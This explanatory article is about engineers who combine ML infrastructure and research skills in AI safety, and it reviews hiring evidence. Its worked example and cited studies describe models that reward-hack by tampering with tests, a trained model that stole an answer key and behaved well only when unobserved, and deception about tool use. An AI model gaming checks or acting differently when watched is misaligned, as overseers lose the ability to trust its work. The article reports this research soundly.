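# Engineers who combine large-scale machine-learning infrastructure skill with research judgment in AI safety

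## What the job combines

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in ways their developers did not intend, and how people can prevent or detect this. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model under chosen conditions, measure what it does, and compare it with a model they trained differently. With large models, this takes two kinds of skill. One is building and running the infrastructure, which is the software and hardware used to train, run and measure models across many processors. The other is research judgment, which many people in the field call "research taste". It is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, design experiments that can answer them, and tell a real result from an artefact. A hybrid engineer is strong in both. A job title may not reveal the combination. Piskala (2026) notes in *The AI Roles Continuum* that Anthropic calls both researchers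 and engineers "member of technical staff".

An invented experiment, close to several that safety teams have published since 2025, shows where each skill comes in.

### The question and the model

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring program often has flaws. If a coding task gives a reward whenever the tests pass, a model can get the reward by making the tests pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a small team asks whether a model that learns to cheat on code in this way also becomes dishonest on unrelated tasks. Stating the question is research work, because the team has to define "dishonest" as something it can count, such as false statements to a customer about a refund, and decide beforehand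 what result would mean "no".

Choosing the model draws on both skills. A small model trains quickly on one machine but may be too weak to find the cheats, or too incoherent for anyone to call its false statements lies. A large one is closer to the frontier models, the most capable at a given time, but costs far more to train. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a similar real experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They picked it because it was large enough to show a signal on their tests and still easy to iterate on. They also used LoRA, which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small added set. This saves a great deal of memory, but they list it as a limitation because training all the parameters might change more of how the model generalises. A seemingly routine engineering decision can therefore limit what a result means.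 The invented team decides to train all 70 billion parameters and runs into a hardware problem.

### Why the model does not fit on one processor

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes text and produces output. In the backward pass, the software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the result. Then a program called the optimizer changes the parameters. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. Ordinary mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which processors handle faster, and keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that rounding does not erase small changes.

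Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what this costs for each parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still follows their count:

| What memory holds | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit parameter | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Adam's two 32-bit averages | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

For the team's model the sum is:

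70 billion parameters × 16 bytes = 1,120 billion bytes, or 1.12 terabytes

1,120 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per processor = 14 processors

The 80 gigabytes are the memory of an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for this work. Fourteen processors is a minimum, since their memory would be completely full. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open book on training with many GPUs, gives the same 1,120 gigabytes, or 1,400 if the software also keeps gradients in 32 bits, which would take eighteen processors. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compressed the stored values to 7 bytes per parameter, which would reduce the number to seven. They measured no loss of quality on standard benchmarks, including the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A team doing RL on a model nearly nine times that size would want to check that quality holds there too.

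The table leaves out activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The backward pass needs them, so they also take up memory, sometimes more than everything else combined. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, working on 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) at a time, Rajbhandari and colleagues put activations at about 60 gigabytes, compared with 24 for everything in the table. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when needed cuts the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but takes a third more computation.

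So the team has to split the work, which is what engineers mean by distributed training. There are several ways to do it:

- Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on each processor, gives each copy different examples and averages the gradients. It speeds up training but does nothing for a model that does not fit in the first place.
- Model parallelism divides the computation inside each layer. The processors then have to exchange results at every layer, which works within one machine and goes badly between machines: Rajbhandari and colleagues got less than 5% of the hardware's peak speed from a 40-billion-parameter model spread over two.
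- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different processors, which sit idle unless a steady supply of small batches keeps them busy.
- Sharding, the method of *ZeRO*, has each processor store a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer values and fetch the other slices when it needs them. In its fullest form it adds about 50% to the communication.

Most of these are systems choices that a good infrastructure engineer can make without knowing what the experiment is about. The exceptions include pipeline methods that need larger batches or work with slightly out-of-date parameters, because either can change how the model learns.

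### Tasks, rollouts and updates

Next the team builds the training tasks. Jose and Stastny took 103 coding problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still cheat by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers directly into its code. The research problem is to know for certain when the model has cheated. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, solved it by scoring each attempt twice, once by the tests that the model could tamper with and once by whether the mathematics was right. They also found that when as few as 1% of the examples in earlier fine-tuning contained cheating, the model learned to cheat and RL then brought the behavior back out. The team therefore also has to examine its model's earlier training.

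On the systems side, this step needs a sandbox, a sealed environment where thousands of untrusted programs can run quickly. Choices made for speed can affect the research. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) dropped problems with long inputs or slow tests to make training more efficient. That is sensible, but it also changes what the model trains on, and someone should check whether the dropped problems are the ones on which a model is most likely to cheat.

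The model then makes its attempts. One complete attempt is a rollout, and running a trained model to produce output is inference. Inference usually takes up most of the running time in RL on long reasoning tasks, as much as 83.1% according to *Laminar* (2025). *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, describes using 20 machines for rollouts and 8 for training on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The problem was that rollouts varied in length. They averaged 14,628 tokens but could run to about 32,000, so if every processor had waited for the longest attempt in its batch, up to 54% of the computing would have been wasted. The developers let new rollouts start as soon as old ones finished and let training run alongside. The improved system cut a training run of the 7-billion-parameter model from about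 15 days to 6. A safety team could use the nine days saved to do a second run and compare it with the first.

This asynchronous style is now common; DeepSeek uses it for nearly all its RL tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one in training. Small numerical differences between inference and training software can distort the learning further. *DORA* (2026) describes two other remedies for slow rollouts. One starts more rollouts than training needs and drops the long ones still running when enough have finished. The other pauses long rollouts and resumes them after the model has changed. In the invented experiment, cheating by ending a program early takes a few words and an honest attempt may take thousands, so dropping long rollouts would discard honest attempts and the model would learn to cheat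 more quickly. An infrastructure engineer would see a speed-up, while a researcher who had not read the code would see a model that learned to cheat surprisingly easily.

The update step turns scores into changes. In GRPO, the algorithm that Jose and Stastny used, the model attempts each problem several times and training compares each score with the group's average. In its simplest form:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

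If two of eight attempts cheat and score 1 while the six honest ones score 0, the average score is 0.25. The cheating attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the honest ones get −0.25, so training pushes the model towards cheating. Once all eight attempts cheat and score 1, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that problem.

Settings at this step often affect both the engineering and the research. Many teams add a KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting behaviour and keeps training stable. Golechha and colleagues tried three strengths and found that under a high penalty the model's written reasoning more often failed to mention the cheating that followed. A team studying dishonesty that raises the penalty for stability may therefore also change what it wants to measure. Piskala gives a simpler example of this overlap. If processors lose too much time sharing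 gradients, an engineer can use a faster communication routine, which is a systems solution, or update the parameters less often and correct for it mathematically, which is a machine-learning solution. Choosing well requires understanding both.

### Evaluation, comparison and the next decision

Evaluation means testing the trained model in a way that others can score and repeat. In one of Jose and Stastny's tests, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by fabricating a compliance violation against a human colleague. They ran the test 100 times for each model and had a second model judge the transcripts. Running such tests at scale, with the same settings for every model, is systems work, but choosing the scenarios is research and can determine the result. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic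 model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key. It appeared aligned in scenarios where no clear grader was visible and misbehaviour would have earned it nothing, so a team that tested only such scenarios would have found nothing wrong.

The team then needs a baseline. Repeating the whole run with the loopholes closed gives a better one than the model before RL, because RL of any kind may change a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tracked deception about tool use through RL in two versions of their o3-mini model. Deception rose in the version that learned to hack its tests and fell in the baseline, so a comparison with the starting model alone would have understated the gap between the two. In Golechha and colleagues' work, one of the no-cheating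 baselines instead drifted slightly towards misalignment, which left it unclear how much of the increase in the cheating model came from cheating.

Each condition also needs several runs, since two runs with identical settings can produce different results. Jose and Stastny did four or five per condition. They found that models became more misaligned when they learned to hack, but not otherwise. They also tried to prevent this by first training the model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, but that made the misalignment worse. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without them. The probability of such a clean separation arising by chance is 0.008, the lowest value possible with nine runs divided this way. Treating each of the hundreds of test answers as a separate experiment would have overstated the precision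 of the result. The team therefore needs statistics to decide how many runs are enough, and its infrastructure limits how many it can do.

The last step is deciding what to do next, which is seldom easy with real results. Golechha and colleagues got consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment. Their most extreme examples came from a configuration mistake that combined two of their set-ups, and they reported the combination as a separate condition. A team in that position could add runs, move to a larger model, rewrite the tests or give up the question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes heavy use of AI agents across the company's research, but people there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up.

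### Research judgment, and who has it

Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines research taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. The experiment above requires more than that, and most of it is visible in the record of which runs a person proposes, which they stop, and which results they distrust. Someone with good judgment proposes the run with closed loopholes before asking for a larger model. They stop a run once the model cheats on every attempt and there is nothing left to learn. When dishonesty suddenly drops to zero, they check that the judge received the full transcripts before they tell anyone. A few such decisions prove little, because luck plays a part and it can take months to learn whether a project was a good choice, but over a year or two colleagues can see whose decisions proved right.

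On this definition, a pure infrastructure engineer can fit the model onto fewer processors and double the speed of rollouts, but relies on others to specify what must stay the same. A researcher who uses other people's systems can design the comparison and read the results, but has to wait or change the question when the experiment needs something the existing tools cannot do. The hybrid engineer can change the system and judge whether the change has affected the answer. Many people fall somewhere between these types.

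The argument for seeking out hybrid engineers rests on three claims:

1. Safety work on frontier models needs both skills.
2. It needs them in one person. Two specialists who talk every day might do as well.
3. Such people are scarce, in the sense that employers want more of them than they can find.

One claim can be true without the other. A run ruined by a bug that none of the researchers could see supports the first claim but doesn't settle the second. A high salary may only reflect rich companies bidding for the same people.

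## What job titles and job advertisements ask for

Companies' descriptions of the people they want are mostly relevant to the second claim, that one person should have both skills. Several companies make this point with the job title "member of technical staff", which is much older than AI safety.

### Where the title comes from

Bell Telephone Laboratories, which did research and development for the American telephone monopoly, used "member of the technical staff" for its highest professional grade. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), a memoir by an engineer who held the title for most of the 1960s, lists the grades below it as technical aid, senior technical aid and associate member. Even the president called himself a member of the technical staff. The title was a rank and did not indicate whether someone did research. In 1965, only about 6% of Bell Labs' more than 14,000 employees worked in its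 formal research area. Most of the rest developed equipment for the telephone network.

Bell Labs did, however, expect its engineers and scientists to do their own laboratory work and to record and interpret their own data, so that the person responsible for an experiment would see anything unexpected. This rule resembles the modern case for hybrid engineers. A researcher who has never read the code that discards long rollouts is in the position the rule was meant to prevent. The rule applied mainly to research, and Noll recalls that teamwork mattered more in development.

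OpenAI took the job title "member of technical staff" from Xerox PARC, the Californian research centre where Xerox developed laser printing and graphical user interfaces. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", as quoted in the news story *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. He credited the computer scientist Alan Kay with telling the founders that PARC used the title, according to a translation of his post on the site traeai. Kay was probably in a position to know, because he arrived at PARC in late 1970, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*. Xerox had created the centre that year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*. Bell Labs was using the title well before then, so PARC may have borrowed it.

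Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave a slightly different account in a Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. The title was in use before McGrew joined, but he believed it was Brockman's own idea, and he described the same purpose. Many of OpenAI's first staff came from Google Brain, where, as McGrew remembered it, people with PhDs did the research and software engineers handled data and implementation, which the researchers felt was not their job. McGrew thought this was bad for the research, because nobody can understand the systems side of their own work without writing the code. His example was Alec Radford, a leading OpenAI researcher without a PhD, who wrote his own data-collection programs and looked closely at the data before deciding what might be possible with it.

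This is a real argument for having both skills in one person, made by someone who managed the work. But it concerns research on making models more capable, and Radford is an exceptional case. The title also didn't bring researchers and engineers together by itself. In 2017, when OpenAI had about 50 people, they were still distinct groups, according to Victor, a reporter at The Information. Brockman started a project to build software that could play the video game Dota 2, partly to get them working together.

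The title now covers such different jobs that readers can't tell from it what someone does. Mayne held it while working out how to word instructions to a model (*How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*). Gregg took it on joining a ChatGPT team as an engineer (*Why I joined OpenAI*, 2026). Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger took it when he moved from being Anthropic's chief product officer to a group that works on the company's coding product. None of the three is necessarily a hybrid engineer.

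### Anthropic's version, and xAI's

Anthropic has stated most fully the principle that engineering and research roles overlap. On its careers page, *Join the team*, as of July 2025, it told applicants that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. It said large models had removed the old boundary between the two. As evidence, it pointed to the job title they share and to its papers, all of which had engineers among their authors, often as first author.

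Later in the same passage, Anthropic described its candidates as "strongly bimodal in both engineering and research experience", meaning that they fell into distinct groups rather than spreading evenly along a range. It had designed its interviews around this, and it advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they would do much better. So although Anthropic said the boundary had dissolved, it still saw two kinds of applicant and tested them differently. This fits the third claim, that people strong in both are scarce. It also suggests that Anthropic could hire people strong in one skill and let them develop the other on the job.

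By November 2026 Anthropic had replaced that page with *Shape how AI meets the world*. The new page keeps the advice to apply as an engineer and the sentence about engineers and researchers, but omits the remark about two kinds of candidate and the shared title, which new hires still receive. It also states that about half of the technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined, so those people cannot have been hybrid engineers when they arrived. The share among safety researchers could be quite different.

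Elon Musk's company xAI instead abolished the title "researcher" in July 2025. An employee, Aditya Gupta, had advertised for an "AI engineer and researcher" to work on training models to reason. Musk replied publicly that the distinction between engineers and researchers was "a thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system" and that xAI was deleting it. NDTV's *There Are Only Engineers* reports the exchange. Musk considered "researcher" a relic of academia that gave some technical staff higher status than others for no good reason.

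Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that research and engineering have different time horizons, as reported in The Hans India's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk's Plan to Merge Research*. Researchers look for new principles and may take years to show results, while engineers build things that should work soon. A company that judges both by the same criteria will tend to reward the work that shows results sooner, and so risks "killing breakthrough innovation". LeCun cited Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC as laboratories that had protected research.

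The title "member of technical staff" comes from two of those three places, but this supports Musk less than it first appears to, because Bell Labs combined the shared title with a separate research area. According to Noll, its department heads met once a year to rank the technical staff within their own division, and papers, talks, patents and internal memoranda all counted. A researcher could therefore hold the same title as a switching engineer without competing with one for a raise. LeCun is concerned with how a company evaluates people and how long it lets them work before expecting results, and a company can get that right or wrong under any title. This matters for safety work because a manager who counts finished systems can mistake a comparison that shows no effect, or a run that someone rightly stopped, for low output.

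### What employers require

Requirements are more informative than titles, since a company will presumably turn some people away for lacking a skill it lists as essential. In 2021, when Anthropic was new, its requirements for engineers were almost entirely about engineering. Candidates had to be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems or numerical computing was welcome but optional, as was being comfortable with current machine-learning papers. Several of the engineers already there had only one of the optional traits or none. A rough test was whether a candidate had thought carefully about AI and the future and could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it.

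Anthropic emphasized engineering because safety research had recently become experimental. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with surprisingly broad abilities, and researchers could now look for problems in a real system instead of only predicting them. These experiments required custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, which few people in the field knew how to manage. Anthropic believed that a shortage of engineers was holding back its safety work more than a shortage of researchers. It therefore selected for engineering skill and relied on employees to learn the rest on the job. Some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and testing changes to model architecture, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs used to call each other.

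Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on severe risks from future AI systems, now similarly requires a researcher to be "a fairly skilled engineer", according to Farquhar and Shah (2026) in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. Being "fairly skilled" is well short of being able to redesign a training system that spans hundreds of processors. Farquhar and Shah think of every role on the team as "member of technical staff", while accepting that some people will be more engineer and others more scientist. Some roles depend mainly on engineering, and applicants for those need not be experienced researchers.

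The team has also changed how it measures engineering skill, and now cares mostly about how productive someone will be with strong coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. All of its engineering interviews allow unlimited use of these agents, and Farquhar and Shah expect most candidates who choose to work without them to fail. The short screening interview leaves out the programming puzzles that software companies commonly set and that applicants can rehearse for months. This kind of interview gives less credit for writing code from memory and probably more for breaking a problem down well and noticing when an agent's solution is wrong, which is close to what research judgment requires when a result looks too good.

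One part of the same team asks for more. In *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, Google DeepMind sought two people to measure how dangerous its models might be and whether its safeguards are adequate. It expected everyone on the team to contribute to both research and engineering and "to be strong in both areas". The work includes thinking of new ways a model could cause harm, designing measurements for them, and using limited computing and staff time for the measurements from which the company would learn most. This is the clearest demand for the combination among the advertisements discussed here. Even so, the engineering skills it required were Python and the ability to navigate unfamiliar code quickly, while experience with the systems that train and run language models was only an advantage.

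For its Alignment Science team in London, Anthropic advertised for someone who could call themselves both a scientist and an engineer. The work would include training models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and seeing how well they succeed. Two other Anthropic advertisements are for roles in reinforcement learning, where the work serves capability as well as safety. *Research Engineer, Universes* is for a team that builds realistic environments in which models learn long tasks, and *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)* is for the team that leads the company's reinforcement learning research. The Horizons advertisement is probably from 2025, since the latest model it mentions is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

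| Role | Engineering and infrastructure required | Research judgment required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and Shah: AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Researchers must be fairly skilled engineers, with coding agents | Varies; some engineering roles need no research experience | No list given |
| Google DeepMind: Risk Assessment | Skilled engineering, especially in Python | Extensive research experience; generating ideas and designing experiments | Engineering experience with language-model training and inference; publications |
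| Anthropic: Alignment Science, London | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering experience | Some experience contributing to empirical AI research | Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines); RL; research papers |
| Anthropic: Universes | Strong software engineering; ability to build robust infrastructure | Good research taste, or else senior technical experience | Large-scale machine-learning infrastructure; distributed systems; influential publications |
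| Anthropic: Horizons | Python, concurrent programming, machine-learning frameworks, systems design | Industry experience in machine-learning research | Distributed systems or high-performance computing; Kubernetes; RL |

"Required" is a little strong for the three Anthropic rows, because the company heads those lists "You may be a good fit if you" and encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every item. All five lists include solid engineering, and four include some evidence of research ability, although Universes accepts senior technical experience instead. None lists experience with large distributed training systems as a requirement. The skill the invented team needed to fit a 70-billion-parameter model onto its processors is either optional or not listed.

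That is odd for Horizons, because the job includes designing core reinforcement learning infrastructure, managing experiments across GPU clusters and debugging distributed systems. Anthropic may expect a good engineer to learn these things quickly, or it may keep its list of essentials short to avoid discouraging strong applicants. Other people may also do much of this work. The Horizons team works with "dedicated RL engineering teams to implement our research at scale", and a Universes engineer works with separate infrastructure teams to get environments into production training. If so, Anthropic meets part of its need for both skills by pairing specialists, and the second claim is weaker than the company's careers page suggests.

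A job with a joint title can also be mostly infrastructure work. The title of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* covers both engineers and scientists, but the first examples in the advertisement are making the cluster more reliable for big jobs and improving throughput.

### From advertisement to hire

Research is a small part of what these companies advertise for. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, sorted the open roles at leading AI companies in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They also counted 21 OpenAI roles in chip development and put these at 3% of the company's total, which allows a rough estimate of the numbers behind the percentages:

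21 roles ÷ 0.03 = about 700 open roles

700 × 0.07 = about 50 research roles

Only some of those 50 would be safety jobs, and fewer still would be hybrid safety roles. The estimate is rough because the 3% is rounded and because an infrastructure job that supports safety research could be counted as engineering. Even with few openings, these engineers could be severely scarce if hardly anyone can do the work. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to ten hires, one, or none. A listing may stay open for a year because no suitable person exists, or because the company wants to see who applies.

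An advertisement also doesn't show whom the company hired. DeepMind may have asked for two people strong in both research and engineering, then hired one strong in research and one strong in engineering. Finding out would require comparing the advertisement with the records of the people hired, then checking who wrote the training code, who designed the comparisons and who decided when to stop a run.

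The most systematic reading of such material so far is a January 2026 position paper by Piskala, who argues that research scientist, research engineer, applied scientist and machine-learning engineer jobs now form one continuous range, and that companies that treat them this way learn and improve their models faster. The evidence comes from job descriptions, accounts of hiring and companies' descriptions of themselves. OpenAI, for instance, asked research engineers both to improve a massive distributed system and to write machine-learning code without bugs. Piskala acknowledges that public material of this kind can be aspirational, that the paper did not measure whether organisations with blended roles do better, and that its claims apply to 2024 and 2025.

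Piskala's account of Anthropic relies on the company's careers page, so the paper does not independently confirm what that page says. The DeepMind advertisement it quotes was for work on AI and sustainability. Its account of Meta draws partly on one new employee's blog, which describes the opposite case, a job with less research than its title suggested. The employee had the title of research scientist but went through what was essentially a standard software engineering interview and expected to write mainly backend software and tools.

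Piskala's chart of roles still assigns the two halves of the hybrid engineer's job to different people. Research scientists are primarily responsible for designing and analysing experiments, and research engineers do this work with the team. Machine-learning engineers have the main responsibility for distributed training, while scientists need only the basics. The chart shows a good deal of overlap between the roles, but roles can overlap without anyone being strong in both areas, as when two specialists each know the basics of the other's work.

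## What hiring managers and team leads say

Job advertisements list what a company wants in a candidate, but not which qualifications it struggles to find. Hiring managers should know, and several organisations have asked them. MATS, a mentorship programme for people entering AI safety research, collected the most detailed answers. It interviewed employers in early 2024 and again in late 2025 to prepare its trainees for the jobs that exist.

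### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) summarises 31 interviews that lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in January 2026 on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS chose the interviewees by looking for every AI safety organisation that was hiring and speaking to the most senior safety person it could get. Kidd remembered the 31 as lab leads and hiring managers, but the report also lists funders, social scientists, strategists and policy experts. All of them spoke anonymously and the report gives only a distilled consensus, so readers can't tell how many ran safety teams at frontier companies.

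The report sorts researchers into three types, while conceding that few people fit only one and that experienced researchers are often hard to classify:

- Connectors link theories about AI risk to experiments and start new lines of research. One example is Buck Shlegeris, known for work on how to use AI systems safely when they may not be trustworthy. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose between them on the basis of their own theoretical models.
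- Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an agenda that already exists, and let each result guide the next. The main example is Ethan Perez. Experienced Iterators make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out and know what they will run the moment processors become free.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are best at communication and at managing people and projects.

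Different organisations wanted different types:

| Organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

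Frontier companies wanted Iterators because they had a long backlog of experiments to run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also required very strong software development skills in virtually every role. Many developers risk "drowning" in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, according to yams and colleagues. Together, these two requirements come close to describing a hybrid engineer. The report adds that universities, laboratories and bootcamps train plenty of people in broadly similar skills, but not always with the balance of research ability and coding speed that the most demanding roles need.

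The match is not exact, however, because someone can be an excellent Iterator while working only on small models or using inference software that other people maintain. None of the three types requires the ability to build large training systems. Kidd insists that Iterators are "not just engineering" and have strong research taste. When the podcast's host suggested that their core skill was machine-learning engineering, Kidd changed this to "scientists and engineers". The type therefore includes people whom an employer might hire for quite different reasons.

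A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, raised a related objection in a comment on the report. The commenter thought the report undervalued research engineers and said one of the team's recent papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. A co-author of the report replied that a research engineer is more or less an Iterator with different technical requirements. That may be true, but the technical requirements are what matter here. If the team needed people to solve hard engineering problems for a study that others had designed, it needed infrastructure engineers and not necessarily hybrids. The same commenter said that the team's most important vacancy was for managers.

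Some growing organisations wanted an Amplifier with research vision but noticed that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they hired for collaborative skills and left the vision to their existing leaders. Kidd describes looking for a great manager with research experience as trying to "hit two bullseyes", and says Google avoids the problem by having separate research managers and people managers. Employers can likewise hire separate people for infrastructure skill and research judgment, which are rarely found together, but they may lose more by doing so. A manager and a research lead who disagree will usually find out in a meeting, but an engineer and a scientist may both fail to notice that a software change has altered a result.

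### What employers told MATS in late 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of interview impressions and not a quantitative study. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they ranged from frontier companies to think tanks and government bodies. Using a single interviewer makes the interviews easier to compare, but it also means one person judged which views were common.

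The main complaint was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations short of supervisors hire only candidates who need little supervision, and they put more trust in a colleague who has worked with the candidate than in credentials, interviews or publications. A few large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but were held back by internal headcount limits, so a need can go unmet even when suitable people exist.

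Teichman found that at frontier companies, safety research and production implementation are distinct roles. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementers build the promising ones into the systems customers use. A measure that reduces harmful outputs in those systems must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Implementation takes senior software engineering skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry. Companies fill these jobs largely from within, because their own engineers know the company's systems and standards.

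This is evidence that production safety work, at least, doesn't need both skills in one person. It also makes scarcity harder to judge from outside, because a company that moves an engineer from its product group to a safety measure doesn't advertise a vacancy or interview outside candidates. It only has to add some knowledge of safety.

The interviewees were much more worried about research judgment. The report calls research taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate", and defines it as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. This definition covers deciding what to work on but leaves out the ability to tell a real result from an artefact, which is the part of research judgment that depends most on understanding the infrastructure. Employers who say that taste is rare may therefore mean that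 few people can choose a good project. The report doesn't show whether they find it equally hard to hire people who would notice that a judge model had received truncated transcripts. The interviewees also lacked engineers who could find their way around large production codebases and quickly understand existing infrastructure, and they proposed several kinds of training to address this.

Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily work of running experiments. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that companies were now looking for "something more like a Connector/Iterator", or at least Iterators with extreme research taste.

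This remark is the closest thing in the two MATS studies to an employer asking outright for a combination of skills. But it combines two research abilities, coming up with an agenda and carrying it out, and doesn't include infrastructure skill. The reason behind it is that AI will do more of the carrying out. The same interviews give some reason to think engineering experience will keep its value. Senior engineers got far more from AI coding tools than junior ones did, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built things that others had to rewrite.

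Forecasts like these deserve some caution. In January 2026 Kidd expected Amplifiers, not Connectors, to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, but he called this a personal prediction that depended on how fast AI improves. The 2024 interviewees also disagreed about future needs. Another commenter on the 2024 report said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations form around one person's idea, so asking existing ones leaves out the people who might have started the next one.

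### Surveys that do not mention hybrid engineers

Hybrid engineers are absent from the list of hard-to-find people in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and runs a job board for AI safety roles, and in 2025 it surveyed 38 people who ran leading organisations working to make advanced AI go well. Asked about the qualities that were hardest to find, they pointed to:

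- people who would make great chiefs of staff
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know about AI.

This counts against the idea that hybrid engineers are the main shortage in AI safety. If a large share of the 38 leaders had been searching for them without success, the summary would probably have mentioned it. It is much weaker evidence about frontier companies, because the survey covered many kinds of organisations, and those that work on policy may never train a model. If five of the 38 leaders ran teams that do large experiments, and all five named hybrid engineers as their hardest hire, that would be 13% of the answers, which might not have been enough to make the list. 80,000 Hours published neither counts nor a response rate, so readers can't check.

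The list appeared in a newsletter for job hunters, and a reader who already speaks Mandarin can act on it at once. According to the newsletter, a short course or fellowship can give talented people enough background to be hired, except in technical AI research.

A later newsletter, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), gave a different list that also leaves out hybrid engineers. It named research managers, executives, founders, communicators, mid-career professionals and people willing to do support work. It noted that a research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves. As its title suggests, the list covers jobs that readers tend to overlook, which would not include research engineering at a famous AI company.

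BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, interviewed hiring managers at technical, policy and communications organisations. Its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that they mainly struggled to find people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks. Among the typical good candidates it describes, the engineer can make sound decisions about the design of databases, machine-learning pipelines and large codebases, and can turn vague requirements into a working system. The research lead is a recognised expert who can take a study from choosing the question to publishing the findings.

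Those profiles split the hybrid engineer's skills between two people. BlueDot stresses in its article that the profiles are composites and only illustrative, so they don't show that no employer wanted both sets of skills in one person. The organisations also had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so they may have described candidates they had some hope of getting.

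### How independent these sources are

The sources agree that senior people are scarce, but they are less independent than they appear, because a good deal of the evidence passed through one organisation. Kidd managed and edited the 2024 MATS report, gave direction to its successor, and was the person 80,000 Hours talked to before writing about overlooked roles. Kidd also commented on a draft of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the hiring posts and documents its author could find in late April 2026. The review concluded that the field lacked senior researchers, and especially research managers, relying heavily on Teichman's report and using BlueDot's interviews as confirmation.

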